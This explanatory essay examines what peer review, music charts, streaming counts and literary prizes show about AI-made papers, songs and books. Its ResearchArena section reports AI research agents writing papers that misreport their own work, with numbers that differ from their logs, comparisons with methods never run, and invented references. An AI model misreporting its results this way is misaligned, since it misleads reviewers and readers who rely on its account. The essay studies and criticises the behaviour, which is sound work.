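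Reviewers understandably took these bibliographies on trust. Looking up one title takes about a minute, but a typical paper in the study had 39 references, and about two thirds of the affected papers had only one or two suspicious ones. A reviewer with three hours may sensibly spend them on the main argument, so we can't infer that reviewers who missed an invented reference also skipped the proofs. But they also had to take the data and experimental logs on trust, and a false number there could do much more damage than a false reference.

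### ResearchArena

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, tested how much this matters for AI-written papers. Their set-up, ResearchArena, gave three commercially available AI agents short guidelines. Each agent then chose an idea, ran experiments, wrote a paper and revised it on its own. It made three attempts in each of 13 areas of computer science, from operating systems to computer vision. This produced 117 papers at about $9 each.

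Zhang and colleagues judged every paper in three ways. An AI reviewer from Stanford read only the manuscript and scored it on ICLR's scale of 0 to 10. Then all three agents reviewed each paper with access to the code, logs and results, and looked up its references online. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files, mainly to check whether the text matched what the agent had done. They did not assess novelty because they considered it too subjective.

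| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Fall in score when reviewers saw the files | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Papers that did not match their code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few or too small experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

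The researchers concluded that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a leading conference, even though Claude Code's papers scored about as well as human ones when judged on the manuscripts alone. The same AI reviewer gave an average of 5.59 to 100 papers that ICLR had accepted in 2025 and 5.34 to 100 that it had rejected, and Claude Code's papers fell between the two. On closer inspection, some papers reported numbers that differed from the agent's own output, or comparisons with methods that the agent had never run.

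When reviewers saw only the manuscript, they misjudged which papers were better as well as how good they were. They scored papers by Codex and Kimi Code higher in fields that need graphics processors, such as computer vision, than in other fields. When reviewers could also see the files, both agents scored higher in the other fields. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agents can write more polished papers in popular fields but have more trouble running the experiments correctly.

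The agents with more false references also had more false results, with Codex lowest on both and Kimi Code highest. A comparison of three agents is only weak evidence, but it gives editors some reason to check a paper's results more closely after finding an invented citation.

The study does not show that human reviewers would have accepted these papers. The reviewer that saw only the manuscripts was an AI, and it judged papers poorly. The researchers sorted its reviews into acceptances and rejections, and found that it had in effect accepted 76 per cent of the papers that ICLR accepted and 52 per cent of those that ICLR rejected. The human reviewers' average scores for the two groups differed by 1.52 points, and the AI's by only 0.25. People might have noticed more of the weaknesses from the text, especially the thin experiments. But a person who reads only the manuscript cannot tell any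 better than the AI that a number in it differs from the one in the log.

The agents also differ too much for one figure to describe AI-written papers in general. In the same set-up, the share of papers that did not match their own files ranged from 5 to 77 per cent across the three agents, and later models may do better than all of them.

### How far an acceptance goes

Acceptance at a selective conference is good evidence that a few qualified readers found a paper clear, plausible and worth presenting. This is a real achievement for an AI system, because its argument has to withstand several hours of expert attention, which SCIgen's papers could not have done. Acceptance is much weaker evidence that the result is correct. It is hardly any evidence that the code does what the text describes or that someone else would get the same numbers, because nobody involved normally checks these things.

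One reply is that human papers pass through the same imperfect filter. Plenty of evidence of its flaws predates AI-written papers. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts a 1982 experiment in which the psychologists Peters and Ceci took twelve published articles, replaced the authors' prestigious affiliations with invented low-status ones, and sent them back to the journals that had printed them. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers recognised an article. Nine articles went through review again, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". The change of affiliation may explain some of those rejections, and the large machine-learning conferences now hide authors' names. Still, either the journals had missed serious flaws the first time or they saw flaws the second time that were not there. *Publishing Without Journals* also cites a former editor of the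 medical journal BMJ, who concluded that peer review is poor at detecting error or fraud.

The reply is right that the same standard should apply to human-written and AI-written papers. If acceptance earns a human-written paper some credit, an AI-written paper that passed the same review deserves the same credit for what the reviewers examined.

The two accepted papers may still differ in how likely they are to be sound, because that also depends on what share of each group's papers are sound. In the earlier example, the conference accepted 60 per cent of sound papers and 15 per cent of unsound ones, so half of the accepted papers were sound when 20 per cent of the submissions were. If only 5 per cent of a group's papers are sound, only about 17 per cent of its accepted papers will be, even with the same reviewers taking the same care. A system that often reports experiments it never ran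 would belong to a group like that.

It is unclear whether AI systems as a whole are in that position. Zhang and colleagues compared the agents' papers with human ones only on the manuscript and did not inspect the human authors' code and logs, so we don't know how much worse, if at all, Codex's 5 per cent is than the usual rate among people.

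## What do music charts and streaming counts show about AI-made songs?

Listeners hear the whole of a song, whereas a reviewer who accepts a paper usually trusts its code and data without checking them. If listeners like a song made with AI, that is fairly direct evidence that an AI system can help make music people like. Charts, however, count purchases, plays or radio broadcasts, which are not the same as liking, and an AI act can lead one of these counts while ranking very low on the others. In November 2025 an AI-made song reached number one on a Billboard country chart with about 3,000 sales. A year later another led South Korea's most closely watched chart for more than a week, which is much stronger evidence of a large audience.

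### What the charts count

Sales charts count each purchase once, however often the buyer plays the song. Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales counts only paid downloads, and the iTunes chart counts only purchases from Apple's store.

Streaming charts count plays on services such as Spotify, so one listener can add to a song's total every day for months. The listener may have searched for the song, or the service may have put it in a recommended playlist.

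According to the 5 December issue of Billboard's *Country Update* (2025), the Country Airplay chart covers 145 radio stations and ranks songs by audience impressions, an estimate of how many times someone heard the song. That week's number one, "Cowgirl" by Parmalee, had 27.2 million impressions from 6,880 plays, or about 4,000 listeners per play. Station programmers choose the songs, so airplay partly reflects acceptance by gatekeepers.

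Billboard's Hot 100 and its main country chart, Hot Country Songs, combine sales, streams and airplay, while the UK's Official Singles Chart combines sales and streams. A position on any of these charts shows only that a song did better than the songs below it in the same period, so a number one may have sold 3,000 copies or 300,000.

### Breaking Rust

Breaking Rust is a fictional country singer. Spotify credits the songs to Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor, who has almost no other presence online. CFJC Today's *AI Country Song Hits Number One On Billboard Chart* (2025) reports that the single "Walk My Walk" topped Country Digital Song Sales in the week of 8 November 2025. The headline is accurate, but readers could easily think it refers to the main country chart. Country radio station 99.5 QYK's *AI-Created Act Breaking Rust Claims Top Spot on Billboard Country Chart* gives an estimate of about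 3,000 sales.

Leading human artists don't sell many more downloads than that. Ella Langley's "Choosin' Texas", which topped the Hot 100 in March 2026, was selling about 6,000 copies a week. Michigan Public's *Sturgill Simpson pulls off an unusual chart feat* (2026), an NPR chart column, calls this "a solid number these days". Judged by downloads alone, Breaking Rust was half as popular as the singer of the top song in the United States.

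"Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust sold about as many downloads as a number-one country hit but had a much smaller streaming audience. In a January 2024 week when "I Remember Everything" by Zach Bryan and Kacey Musgraves led Hot Country Songs, it had 21.5 million US streams and 4,000 downloads, or more than 5,000 streams per download (Billboard's *Country Update*, 2024). "Walk My Walk" had 3.6 million Spotify streams in total by mid-November 2025. The comparison is rough, since the first streaming figure covers all US services for one week and the second covers a single service since the song's release.

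Human artists also reach high positions on the sales chart with very few copies. An August issue of Billboard's *Country Update* (2025) and a May issue of Billboard's *Country Update* (2026) give two of these examples:

| Song | Date | Copies sold in the week | Position on Country Digital Song Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tim McGraw, "Live Like You Were Dying" | January 2024 | 3,000 | 3 |
| Morgan Wallen, Lil Wayne and Rick Ross, "Miami" | July 2025 | 4,000 | 1 |
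| Breaking Rust, "Walk My Walk" | November 2025 | about 3,000 (estimate) | 1 |
| Miranda Lambert, "Crisco" | May 2026 | 1,000 | 13 |

McGraw's song, a hit from 2004, returned to the chart partly because iTunes had cut its price to 69 cents. Its sales rose by 1,547 per cent, which implies that it had sold only about 180 copies the week before. At 69 cents each, 3,000 copies cost $2,070, so a discount, a small group of fans or one buyer could move a song to the top of this chart. Nobody has shown that anyone bought "Walk My Walk" in bulk, but its chart position alone doesn't rule that out.

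Breaking Rust did have a real following. By mid-November the act had about 2.3 million monthly listeners on Spotify, meaning people who had played at least one of its songs in the past month. That is a substantial audience for an unknown singer, although the 3.6 million streams of "Walk My Walk" come to fewer than two per monthly listener. Many people evidently tried the music, but there is less evidence that they returned to it.

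Radio airplay adds little evidence. Neither Breaking Rust nor Cain Walker, another AI act with a top-ten download that November, had a song on the 60-song Country Airplay chart in early December. But songs can climb that chart slowly ("Cowgirl" took 48 weeks to reach the top), and radio programmers may have avoided the AI acts for reasons other than quality.

### Eddie Dalton on iTunes

Eddie Dalton, an AI-generated blues singer, showed even more clearly that songs can chart on few sales. At the start of April 2026, The Washington Times (2026) reported at least three Dalton songs in the iTunes top 10, with "Another Day Old" at number one for nearly a week. UnHerd (2026) later counted 11 Dalton songs in the top 100. According to Barrientos, in *Fake AI Singer “Eddie Dalton” Just Hijacked iTunes*, those 11 places took about 6,900 sales, or roughly 630 per song on average. Another AI act, IngaRose,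 led the US and global iTunes charts on 17 April with "Celebrate Me" (Pulse Nigeria, *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart*, 2026).

Complete Music Update's *Eddie Dalton's actually quite modest chart success sparks further debate* reports that "Another Day Old" reached number two on the UK's Official Singles Sales Chart, which leaves out streams. The song wasn't in the top 100 of the main Official Singles Chart that week, or among the 200 most streamed songs on Spotify in the UK. Newspapers in Britain had mistakenly reported that it was number two on the main chart.

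Bella Kay's "iloveitiloveitiloveit" was number two on the main chart. It had 4.1 million Spotify streams in the UK that week and more than 177 million worldwide since its release. "Another Day Old" had 1.73 million worldwide, about a hundredth as many.

Early coverage in Showbiz411's *Pop Charts* (2026) asked whether fans were really buying Dalton's songs, since the songs had no traction on streaming services. Complete Music Update also suggested that someone may have bought downloads to raise the chart position. Buying your own song is against the rules but cheap, because the money comes back minus the store's cut. That cut is then a marketing expense, and the chart position did bring coverage in national newspapers. Neither publication proves that anyone did this. Dallas Little, who created Dalton, says that he writes the songs himself and labels the videos as AI-generated, and that many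 listeners know this and enjoy the music anyway.

### Larger audiences in 2026

The clearest success so far came from South Korea. "The Adult I Dreamed Of", a rock ballad by the AI music project MEOMURU, came out on 23 June 2026. Pyo (2026), in *AI music tops local chart*, describes how it spread as background music on Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts, led YouTube's daily chart of popular music videos in Korea in September, and on 13 November reached number one on the Top 100 of Melon, the country's largest music streaming platform. The song had no established fans or television promotion, and it stayed at number one for more than a week against new releases by well-known K-pop groups.

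On 29 November it also won *Inkigayo*, a weekly television show that ranks three nominated songs by a combined score. Pyo's *AI-voiced song beats TXT, ILLIT to top local music show, reigniting debate* (2026) reports that 4,883 of the song's 4,997 points came from digital music, 113 from broadcast airplay and one from viewers voting in advance. It got no points for album sales, social media or live voting. The girl group ILLIT came second with 4,834 points.

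Fans of K-pop groups buy albums and organise votes to support the performers, but MEOMURU has no performer to support. Its score came almost entirely from people playing the song. Such a score is arguably a better measure of whether people want to hear a recording than one that depends on loyal fans. But it also suggests that the project had a popular song without becoming a popular act.

Josh Fawaz, an Australian DJ, released a cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" that uses AI vocals and drums. *Australian DJ Adds AI Credits to Top Charting Song After Backlash* (Lochrie, 2026) reports that the cover spent four weeks at the top of Australia's national airplay chart and had more than 38 million Spotify streams by July. It also reached number two on the ARIA Top 20 Australian Singles Chart. The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) reserves that chart for Australian artists, so several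 songs by foreign artists may have been more popular in the country.

Fawaz added the AI credits on Spotify in July, after an investigation by the broadcaster ABC. Commercial radio kept playing the song. It held third place in the following week's chart with 2 per cent more plays, and only one network seemed to have dropped it because of the controversy, according to The Music's *Australian Commercial Radio On AI Music*. Lauren Joyce, a former head of content at the company that owns the Kiis stations, said "this track earned its spins", because a programmer's job is to play what people want to hear. Nic Kelly, a presenter on the rival Hit Network, answered that listeners would care if they knew how the song was made.

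The stations' decision doesn't settle that disagreement, because many radio listeners would never have seen the Spotify credits. The charts are slightly more informative. The song was fourth on the Australian singles chart in mid-July and, according to *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (McGuirk, 2026), still fourth on 25 August. More than a month of publicity about the AI evidently hadn't driven most of the song's audience away.

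In the United States, "Rubberz" by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin reached number 58 on the Hot 100. Flexin and his producer denied that AI had generated it. But the makers of the music generator Treblo released a tool that rated the song "very likely Treblo", and a co-founder said someone appeared to have used the company's model. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026) therefore calls it the first AI-generated Hot 100 hit, and "genuinely terrible". The song fell 18 places short of the US Top 40, the milestone in the 2017 survey of AI researchers, but came much closer to it than a download chart could show.

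"Papaoutai (Afro-Soul)", an AI-generated version of the Belgian singer Stromae's 2013 hit, peaked at number seven on the Official Nigeria Top 100. It stayed on the chart for 16 weeks and had 6 million streams in Nigeria, according to *The Biggest African Song of 2026 Isn't Human* (2026), an article by the chart's compiler, TurnTable Charts. "Let Me Be", by the AI act The Second Voice, peaked at number 28 on the chart but passed 200 million streams worldwide, more than any other African record of the year up to that point. According to the article, 2026 had been a slow year for African music, with no runaway hit by a human star. The songs might have placed lower against stronger competition, although 200 million streams is a large number in any year.

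### What the AI contributed

No AI system made any of these songs alone. People chose the material, and in several cases they wrote some of it or edited the system's output. Most of the songs had some other advantage.

| Recording | Part done by AI | Part done by people | Other likely help |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Another Day Old" | Voice and recording | Songwriting, according to Dallas Little | Possibly bulk purchases |
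| "Like a Prayer" | Vocals and drums | Original song by Madonna and Patrick Leonard; production by Fawaz | A famous song; Australian radio quotas |
| "The Adult I Dreamed Of" | First versions of the melody and arrangement; vocals | Concept, lyrics and editing | Short videos |
| "Rubberz" | Apparently most of the song | Prompts and choice of result | The rapper's existing audience |
| "Papaoutai (Afro-Soul)" | New recording | Original song by Stromae | A famous song |

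A cover's success is evidence about the performance more than the composition. People had liked "Like a Prayer" for decades before Fawaz released his version, and *AI Madonna rework was #1 on Australian radio charts* (Waworuntu, 2026) reports that Madonna and Leonard still receive the songwriting royalties. The cover shows that AI vocals can succeed on commercial radio, but not that the system could have written the tune. Nobody released the same arrangement with a human singer, so we don't know whether that version would have done better or worse.

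Australian radio stations also had a reason to choose this cover. They must play a certain amount of Australian music, and an Australian DJ's cover of a world-famous song counts towards the quota. In one week of July, it made up 36 per cent of the Australian music KIIS Sydney played on weekdays between 6 am and 6 pm. Without the quota, the station might have given some of those plays to foreign songs.

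The MEOMURU ballad is better evidence of composing ability because it was a new song. Its producers, Lee Yong-seok and Choi Sung-hyuk, wrote the lyrics and used Suno, a service that generates music from text prompts, for the melody, arrangement and vocals. They then refined the melody and chords and corrected the unnatural Korean pronunciation. Both had written songs for Korean singers for about a decade. The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026) attributes the song's popularity partly to its lyrics, especially among people in their thirties and forties, who recognised the gap between the adult life they had imagined and the one they had.

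The Korea Daily's *AI musician Meomure* (2026) describes in more detail how the producers made their next single, using a similar method. They generated melodies in Suno, moved the promising segments into ordinary music software, reworked the chords and arrangement, and fed the result back into Suno to add depth. Musicians recorded guitars, bass and backing vocals, and people did the final mixing. The process took about a month. A listener who enjoys the finished song can't tell which of the good ideas came from Suno and which from two experienced composers.

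This kind of selection is common. Nashville songwriters told Billboard that they often run a song through Suno three or more times before they get a version they like, and that even this version usually needs changes. A hit made this way shows that the system can produce something good enough for a skilled person to find and finish, but it is weaker evidence of what a beginner would get on the first attempt.

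Promotion is harder to separate from the music. Short videos carried the MEOMURU song to people who had never heard of the project, but they then had to play it on Melon for it to reach number one. The rapper Fenix Flexin already had an audience from the group Shoreline Mafia, so some people probably played "Rubberz" because of him. TurnTable Charts credits playlists, TikTok clips and recommendation algorithms for much of the success of "Let Me Be", but doesn't report how many of the 200 million streams came from them.

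The AI systems still deserve some credit. Human pop stars also rely on songwriters, producers, famous names and playlists, and people don't usually conclude that the singers can't sing. The same reasoning supports the limited claim that by 2026 AI systems could produce vocals and backing tracks that a mass audience would play repeatedly, at least when people with experience in music chose and finished the results.

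### Deezer's uploads and streams

The hits are a tiny selection of all AI-made music. The French streaming service Deezer has used software to identify fully AI-generated tracks since January 2025, and it publishes the counts. Most of the following figures come from Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), an April announcement with some later updates. The figures for January 2026 come from Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* (2026).

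| | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of daily uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 10,000 | about 10% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | 44% |
| July 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% at the June peak |

Listening has not grown to match. In April these tracks accounted for 1 to 3 per cent of all streams on Deezer, and *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) gives the same range for October. Deezer classed up to 85 per cent of streams of these tracks in 2025 as fraudulent, meaning that someone had manipulated play counts, typically with automated accounts, to collect royalties.

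Fully AI-generated tracks account for 1 to 3 per cent of streams on Deezer. If 85 per cent of those streams are fraudulent, real listening to AI tracks makes up about 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams. This estimate is rough because it applies a 2025 fraud rate to 2026 streams, and Deezer says "up to" 85 per cent. The background notes to the April announcement also contain a figure of 70 per cent, which would double the estimate to between 0.3 and 0.9 per cent.

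Deezer put the fraudulent share of all its streams at 8 per cent, or 800 in every 10,000. On the same assumptions, AI tracks account for 85 to 255 of these 800, roughly a tenth to a third, and the rest go to recordings that Deezer has not identified as fully AI-generated. But a stream of an AI track is about ten times as likely to be fraudulent as the average stream, so a raw play count is much weaker evidence of an audience for an AI song than for a human one.

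AI music makes up 44 per cent of uploads and less than half a per cent of real listening, but this gap is weak evidence that almost nobody wants it. New uploads compete with decades of older recordings, so even excellent new music would get a much smaller share of streams than of uploads. Deezer says that most AI tracks are never streamed and that the main purpose of uploading them is fraud. Someone who uploads thousands of tracks for bots to play has little reason to make them good, so the average track reflects what uploaders were willing to release more than what the system could do.

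Deezer also holds down AI music's share of streams itself. It keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, and had done so for more than 42 million tracks by August 2026, though listeners can still search for them. Deezer credits these measures for the low consumption. *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that in July the company announced it would also delete AI tracks that were linked to fraud or had gone unplayed for several months. The low share of streams therefore reflects Deezer's policy as well as demand, and nobody outside the company can say how much each contributes.

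The figures also leave out most of the hits in this section, because Deezer's system looks for tracks that come entirely from an AI generator and does not usually tag songs that combine AI with human work. A song with human lyrics, live guitars and AI vocals would probably count as ordinary music.

Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57 per cent of the over 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other platforms in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. One track is a low threshold, and some people may have saved someone else's long playlist without ever playing the AI song in it. People who switch to Deezer may also differ from other listeners. Even so, the figure suggests that AI music reaches more than a tiny share of listeners when a service doesn't restrict it.

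## What does publication or a readership show about AI-written books?

Reading a novel takes several hours, compared with a few minutes for hearing a song, so people buy most books before they know whether they will like them. A sale mainly shows that the cover, the description or other readers' comments appealed to someone. A publisher's editor can read the whole text before deciding, so a publishing contract ought to be better evidence of quality. The best-known test of that idea is *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard. Hachette, one of the world's largest publishers, released it in Britain in 2025 and withdrew it four months later over suspected AI use.

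### *Shy Girl*

Ballard self-published the novel in February 2025. Its broke, depressed heroine agrees to live as a rich man's pet if he pays her debts. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the book at first received positive reviews and thousands of ratings on Goodreads, a site where readers give books up to five stars. By March 2026 it had more than 4,900 ratings, averaging 3.51, according to Cavender in *Buzzy Horror novel Shy Girl cancelled for AI use*. That average includes ratings made after the accusations began, so it is a poor guide to what the first readers thought.

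The doubts started in mid-2025. In *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, Wall describes a Reddit post by someone who claimed to be a book editor and complained that almost every noun had an adjective, many actions came with similes, and descriptions came in lists of three. Hachette's British arm published the novel anyway in November 2025. It sold about 1,800 print copies in Britain, according to sales data in The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*. A nearly three-hour YouTube video arguing that the book was "ai slop" reached 1.2 million views.

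Max Spero, a founder of the AI-detection company Pangram, then ran the text through its software, which estimated that AI had generated 78 per cent of it. The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books* adds that the New York Times ran several detectors and found recurring patterns typical of AI, including gaps in logic and too many melodramatic adjectives. The newspaper took its evidence to Hachette, which cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one on 19 March 2026. *Hachette Cancels 'Shy Girl' For Being AI Generated* (Somers, 2026) reports that Hachette says it made the decision before the newspaper's article came out. But the newspaper had already approached the company before it made that decision.

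Ballard denies using AI to write the book. She told the New York Times that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version had used it, and according to Publishers Weekly (2026), she said this happened without her knowledge. In *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel*, published in the newsletter countercraft, the novelist Lincoln Michel quotes an earlier comment in which she apparently wrote that the editor "changed a lot of the wording" and that she had no time to check the changes. She says she is taking legal action. Hachette has mentioned a long review of the text but has not said how much of the text it believes AI wrote.

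Her account and the 78 per cent estimate could both be right. If an AI reworded most of the sentences, the text would look machine-made to a detector, which examines only wording, even if Ballard had invented the plot and the characters. On Ballard's account, the case shows that an AI-edited novel can get published, but editing a novel takes much less ability than writing one.

Hachette's decision may not have rested on a close reading either. The industry consultant Thad McIlroy, whom Publishers Weekly quotes, says that publishers buy self-published books mainly because of online chatter and the resulting sales. Michel suspects that Hachette did little more than correct typos, though he has no inside knowledge. If they are right, Hachette was largely betting that the book would stay popular, and the contract adds little evidence beyond the earlier ratings and sales.

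Michel thinks the book is bad, but he concedes a point to "the AI boosters" because some people bought and enjoyed it. He concludes that AI writing may have reached the level of bad human writing that sells. This seems fair if AI did write most of the book, and the readers who liked the book are better evidence for his conclusion than the contract is.

### Self-published books

A publisher chooses a few manuscripts and pays to produce them, but a self-publishing store sells almost any file that meets its rules on matters such as format and copyright. The fact that a book is on sale there therefore shows only that nobody found a reason to remove it.

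In September 2023 Amazon limited authors on Kindle Direct Publishing, the best-known self-publishing service, to three new titles a day, which still allowed more than 1,000 a year. It also began asking them to declare AI-generated text, images and translations. Authors made this declaration to Amazon, not to readers, and did not have to mention AI that had only helped them edit or brainstorm.

The number of books has grown quickly. FutureParty's *Shy Girl Novel Is Pulled From Publishing* gives counts from Bowker, a company that tracks the book industry:

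| | Titles |
|---|---|
| Self-published, 2024 | 2.5 million |
| Self-published, 2025 | 3.5 million |
| From traditional publishers, 2025 | 642,000 |

The one-year increase in self-published titles was thus larger than the total output of traditional publishers. Michel says the rise is "almost certainly because of AI". That is plausible, but Bowker's title count doesn't show how the books were written or how many people read them.

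Some authors make money by publishing many books. Wall reports that the romance writer Coral Hart told the New York Times about using AI to write and self-publish 200 books under 21 pen names. Michel, apparently describing the same case, mentions hundreds of books that each found few readers but together brought in some income. An author with 200 books can earn a living even if each sells badly, so total income is weak evidence that any one of them is good. By sales per book, *Shy Girl* was the greater success, with 1,800 print sales of a single edition.

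Book sales also leave out the fiction people read in chatbot conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT and found that over a third involved generating fiction, including original stories, roleplay, fan fiction and erotica. A small group of heavy users accounted for much of it. Some repeatedly asked for variations on the same story over long periods, which suggests that they enjoyed the results, whatever a critic would have thought of them.

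### Prizewinners whose AI use is known

Literary prizes are more selective than stores, and their judges normally read the work. But a prize goes to a whole book, and the AI may have contributed very little of it.

Rie Kudan won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in January 2024 with *Tokyo Sympathy Tower*. She then told reporters that a small portion came word for word from ChatGPT, according to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT Helped Write This Award-Winning Japanese Novel*. In November 2026 Philippe Jaenada won the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary prize, and acknowledged using AI three times in his novel. Schwartz's *Philippe Jaenada dévoile les trois usages de ChatGPT dans son Goncourt* (2026) lists a hidden sentence, a ChatGPT answer that the book mocks, and some technical help. He used AI partly to "play with" the reader, according to Euronews' *Winner of France's top literary prize admits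 using AI for novel* (2026). The judges are very unlikely to have given him the prize for the ChatGPT answer, since he included it to make fun of ChatGPT.

A Japanese web-fiction contest provides much stronger evidence. Busby (2026), in *AI novel that won literature contest has awards taken away*, reports that a largely AI-generated novel won both the grand prize and the readers' choice award in a contest run by the publisher AlphaPolis. The company cancelled the planned book and manga adaptation because the novel conflicted with new rules against AI-generated entries, but it still lists the title as a winner. Both judges and ordinary readers preferred the novel to its competitors. How impressive that is depends on how strong the competitors were and how much the entrant planned, selected and rewrote.

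### Prizewinners accused of using AI

In other cases the writers deny using AI, and the organisers who investigated have sided with them. The most prominent of these writers is Jamir Nazir, a Trinidadian whose story "The Serpent in the Grove" won the Caribbean section of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. According to The Free Press (2026), readers and a panel of five judges cut 7,806 entries to 200, then 25, then five regional winners. Two days after the announcement, the writer Nabeel Qureshi called the story "ChatGPT-generated" and its win "a major milestone for AI". Pangram (2026) reports that its detector rated the story 100 per cent AI-generated and found strong signs of AI in two of the other four winners.

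The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, judges entries anonymously. In May, Farook (2026) explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that the foundation did not use AI detectors, because entrants had not consented to having unpublished work uploaded to them, and that it had to rely on trust. The foundation then spent a month interviewing the winners and examining their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. Farook (2026) announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the foundation was satisfied that nobody had used AI to write the winning stories. Nazir later won the overall prize.

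The literary magazine Granta, which had published the winners for more than a decade, ended the partnership. Its publisher, Sigrid Rausing, said the judges might have rewarded "an instance of AI plagiarism" and that "perhaps we never will know". Newswav reports that Granta had shown the story to the chatbot Claude, whose assessment was that a person had almost certainly not written it unaided. A chatbot's assessment of a text's origin is much weaker evidence than dated drafts, and detectors also make mistakes.

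The Caine Prize for African Writing faced a similar dispute after The Atlantic published allegations about its 2026 winner, "The Blue Fighter" by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza. According to Literary Hub's *Whose Language?* (2026), the prize's trustees interviewed him, the judges and the magazine that first printed the story, and an independent forensic investigator analysed the metadata of his drafts. The trustees found "no evidence" of generative AI and let the award stand, according to Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner* (2026).

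So neither story belongs on a list of AI successes. Even if one of the five Commonwealth winners had been AI-written, that alone wouldn't have shown that AI writes well, although only about one entry in 1,560 became a regional winner. If a fifth of the entries had also been AI-written, picking five winners at random would have produced one AI-written winner on average, and nobody knows the real share.

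Publishers' reactions don't prove who wrote a book either. Literary Hub lists several other authors who denied similar allegations. The Nigerian writer Jerry Falade lost a $2 million deal for a crime novel, while HM Wolfe's *Daggermouth* went ahead. Wall points out about *Shy Girl* that a cancellation looks like confirmation of guilt, even though the publisher may only have had doubts.

### Blind tests of short passages

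Researchers can avoid the problem of disputed authorship by commissioning the texts themselves. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Almost all the writers held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA). The researchers paid them $75 per passage and set no time limit.

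The researchers gave AI systems the same task in two ways. One was to give GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions as the writers: 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what should happen in the passage. The other was to fine-tune GPT-4o, training it further on the complete works of one author at a time. They did this for 30 living authors and left out the passages that the writers and models had to imitate.

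The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. For writing quality, readers saw only the two passages. For style, they also saw the original author's. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage:

| | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
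| Instructions only, quality | about 27% | about 57% |
| Instructions only, style | about 29% | about 51% |
| Fine-tuned on the author, quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned on the author, style | 74% | 80% |

The percentages for fine-tuned models come from the paper, and the others are conversions of its odds ratios. These ratios make the preferences look more extreme than they are. For example, when trained readers judged style after fine-tuning, they chose the AI 74 per cent of the time, or nearly three to one, but the paper gives an odds ratio of 8.16, which is easily misread as eight to one. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI (74 to 26) by the odds of choosing the human (26 to 74), which is the same as squaring the odds of choosing the AI.

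*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes an experiment with the same design, with 28 expert and 131 lay judges. The experts preferred human writing in 82.7 per cent of cases when the models were given only instructions, but preferred AI writing in 62 per cent after the models were fine-tuned. These figures differ somewhat from those in the table, perhaps because of how the researchers counted the votes, but they show the same reversal.

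Lay readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, whereas the experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives. The lay readers in the 2025 study also barely agreed with one another about quality. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 when judging passages from models given only instructions, while the experts scored 0.41. The lay readers' 57 per cent is therefore an average of very mixed tastes. In a New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, a similar share, 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers, preferred the AI passages.

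This study is better evidence of capability than the publication of *Shy Girl*, because the researchers fixed the conditions in advance and reported the failures. Each fine-tuned model wrote one passage for its author, so nobody picked the best of many attempts. The AI passages won more than half of the quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors.

But the human writers, mostly students, were imitating celebrated authors, which may not be what they do best. Everyone also received a summary of the events, so the test measured how well a system could turn a given scene into good prose, not whether it could think of a scene worth writing.

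The judges did not know who had written what, but book buyers often do. *Know Your Author* (2026) examines that difference by giving AI-written vignettes a human byline, an AI byline or none.

### From a passage to a novel

A novel of 100,000 words is about 220 times as long as the passages in these tests. Its author must keep track of what each character knows, prepare for later events and make the ending follow from the beginning. If a system had a 1 per cent chance of introducing a serious contradiction in each 450-word passage, independently of the others, only about 11 per cent of its novels would be free of serious contradictions. A reader who compared single passages would almost never notice the problem.

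Stylistic habits also become more noticeable when repeated over a whole book. A striking simile may help a short passage win a comparison, but a steady supply of them may become tiresome by the hundredth page. Several of the complaints about *Shy Girl* were about this kind of repetition, including its many lists of three, which would be harmless individually.

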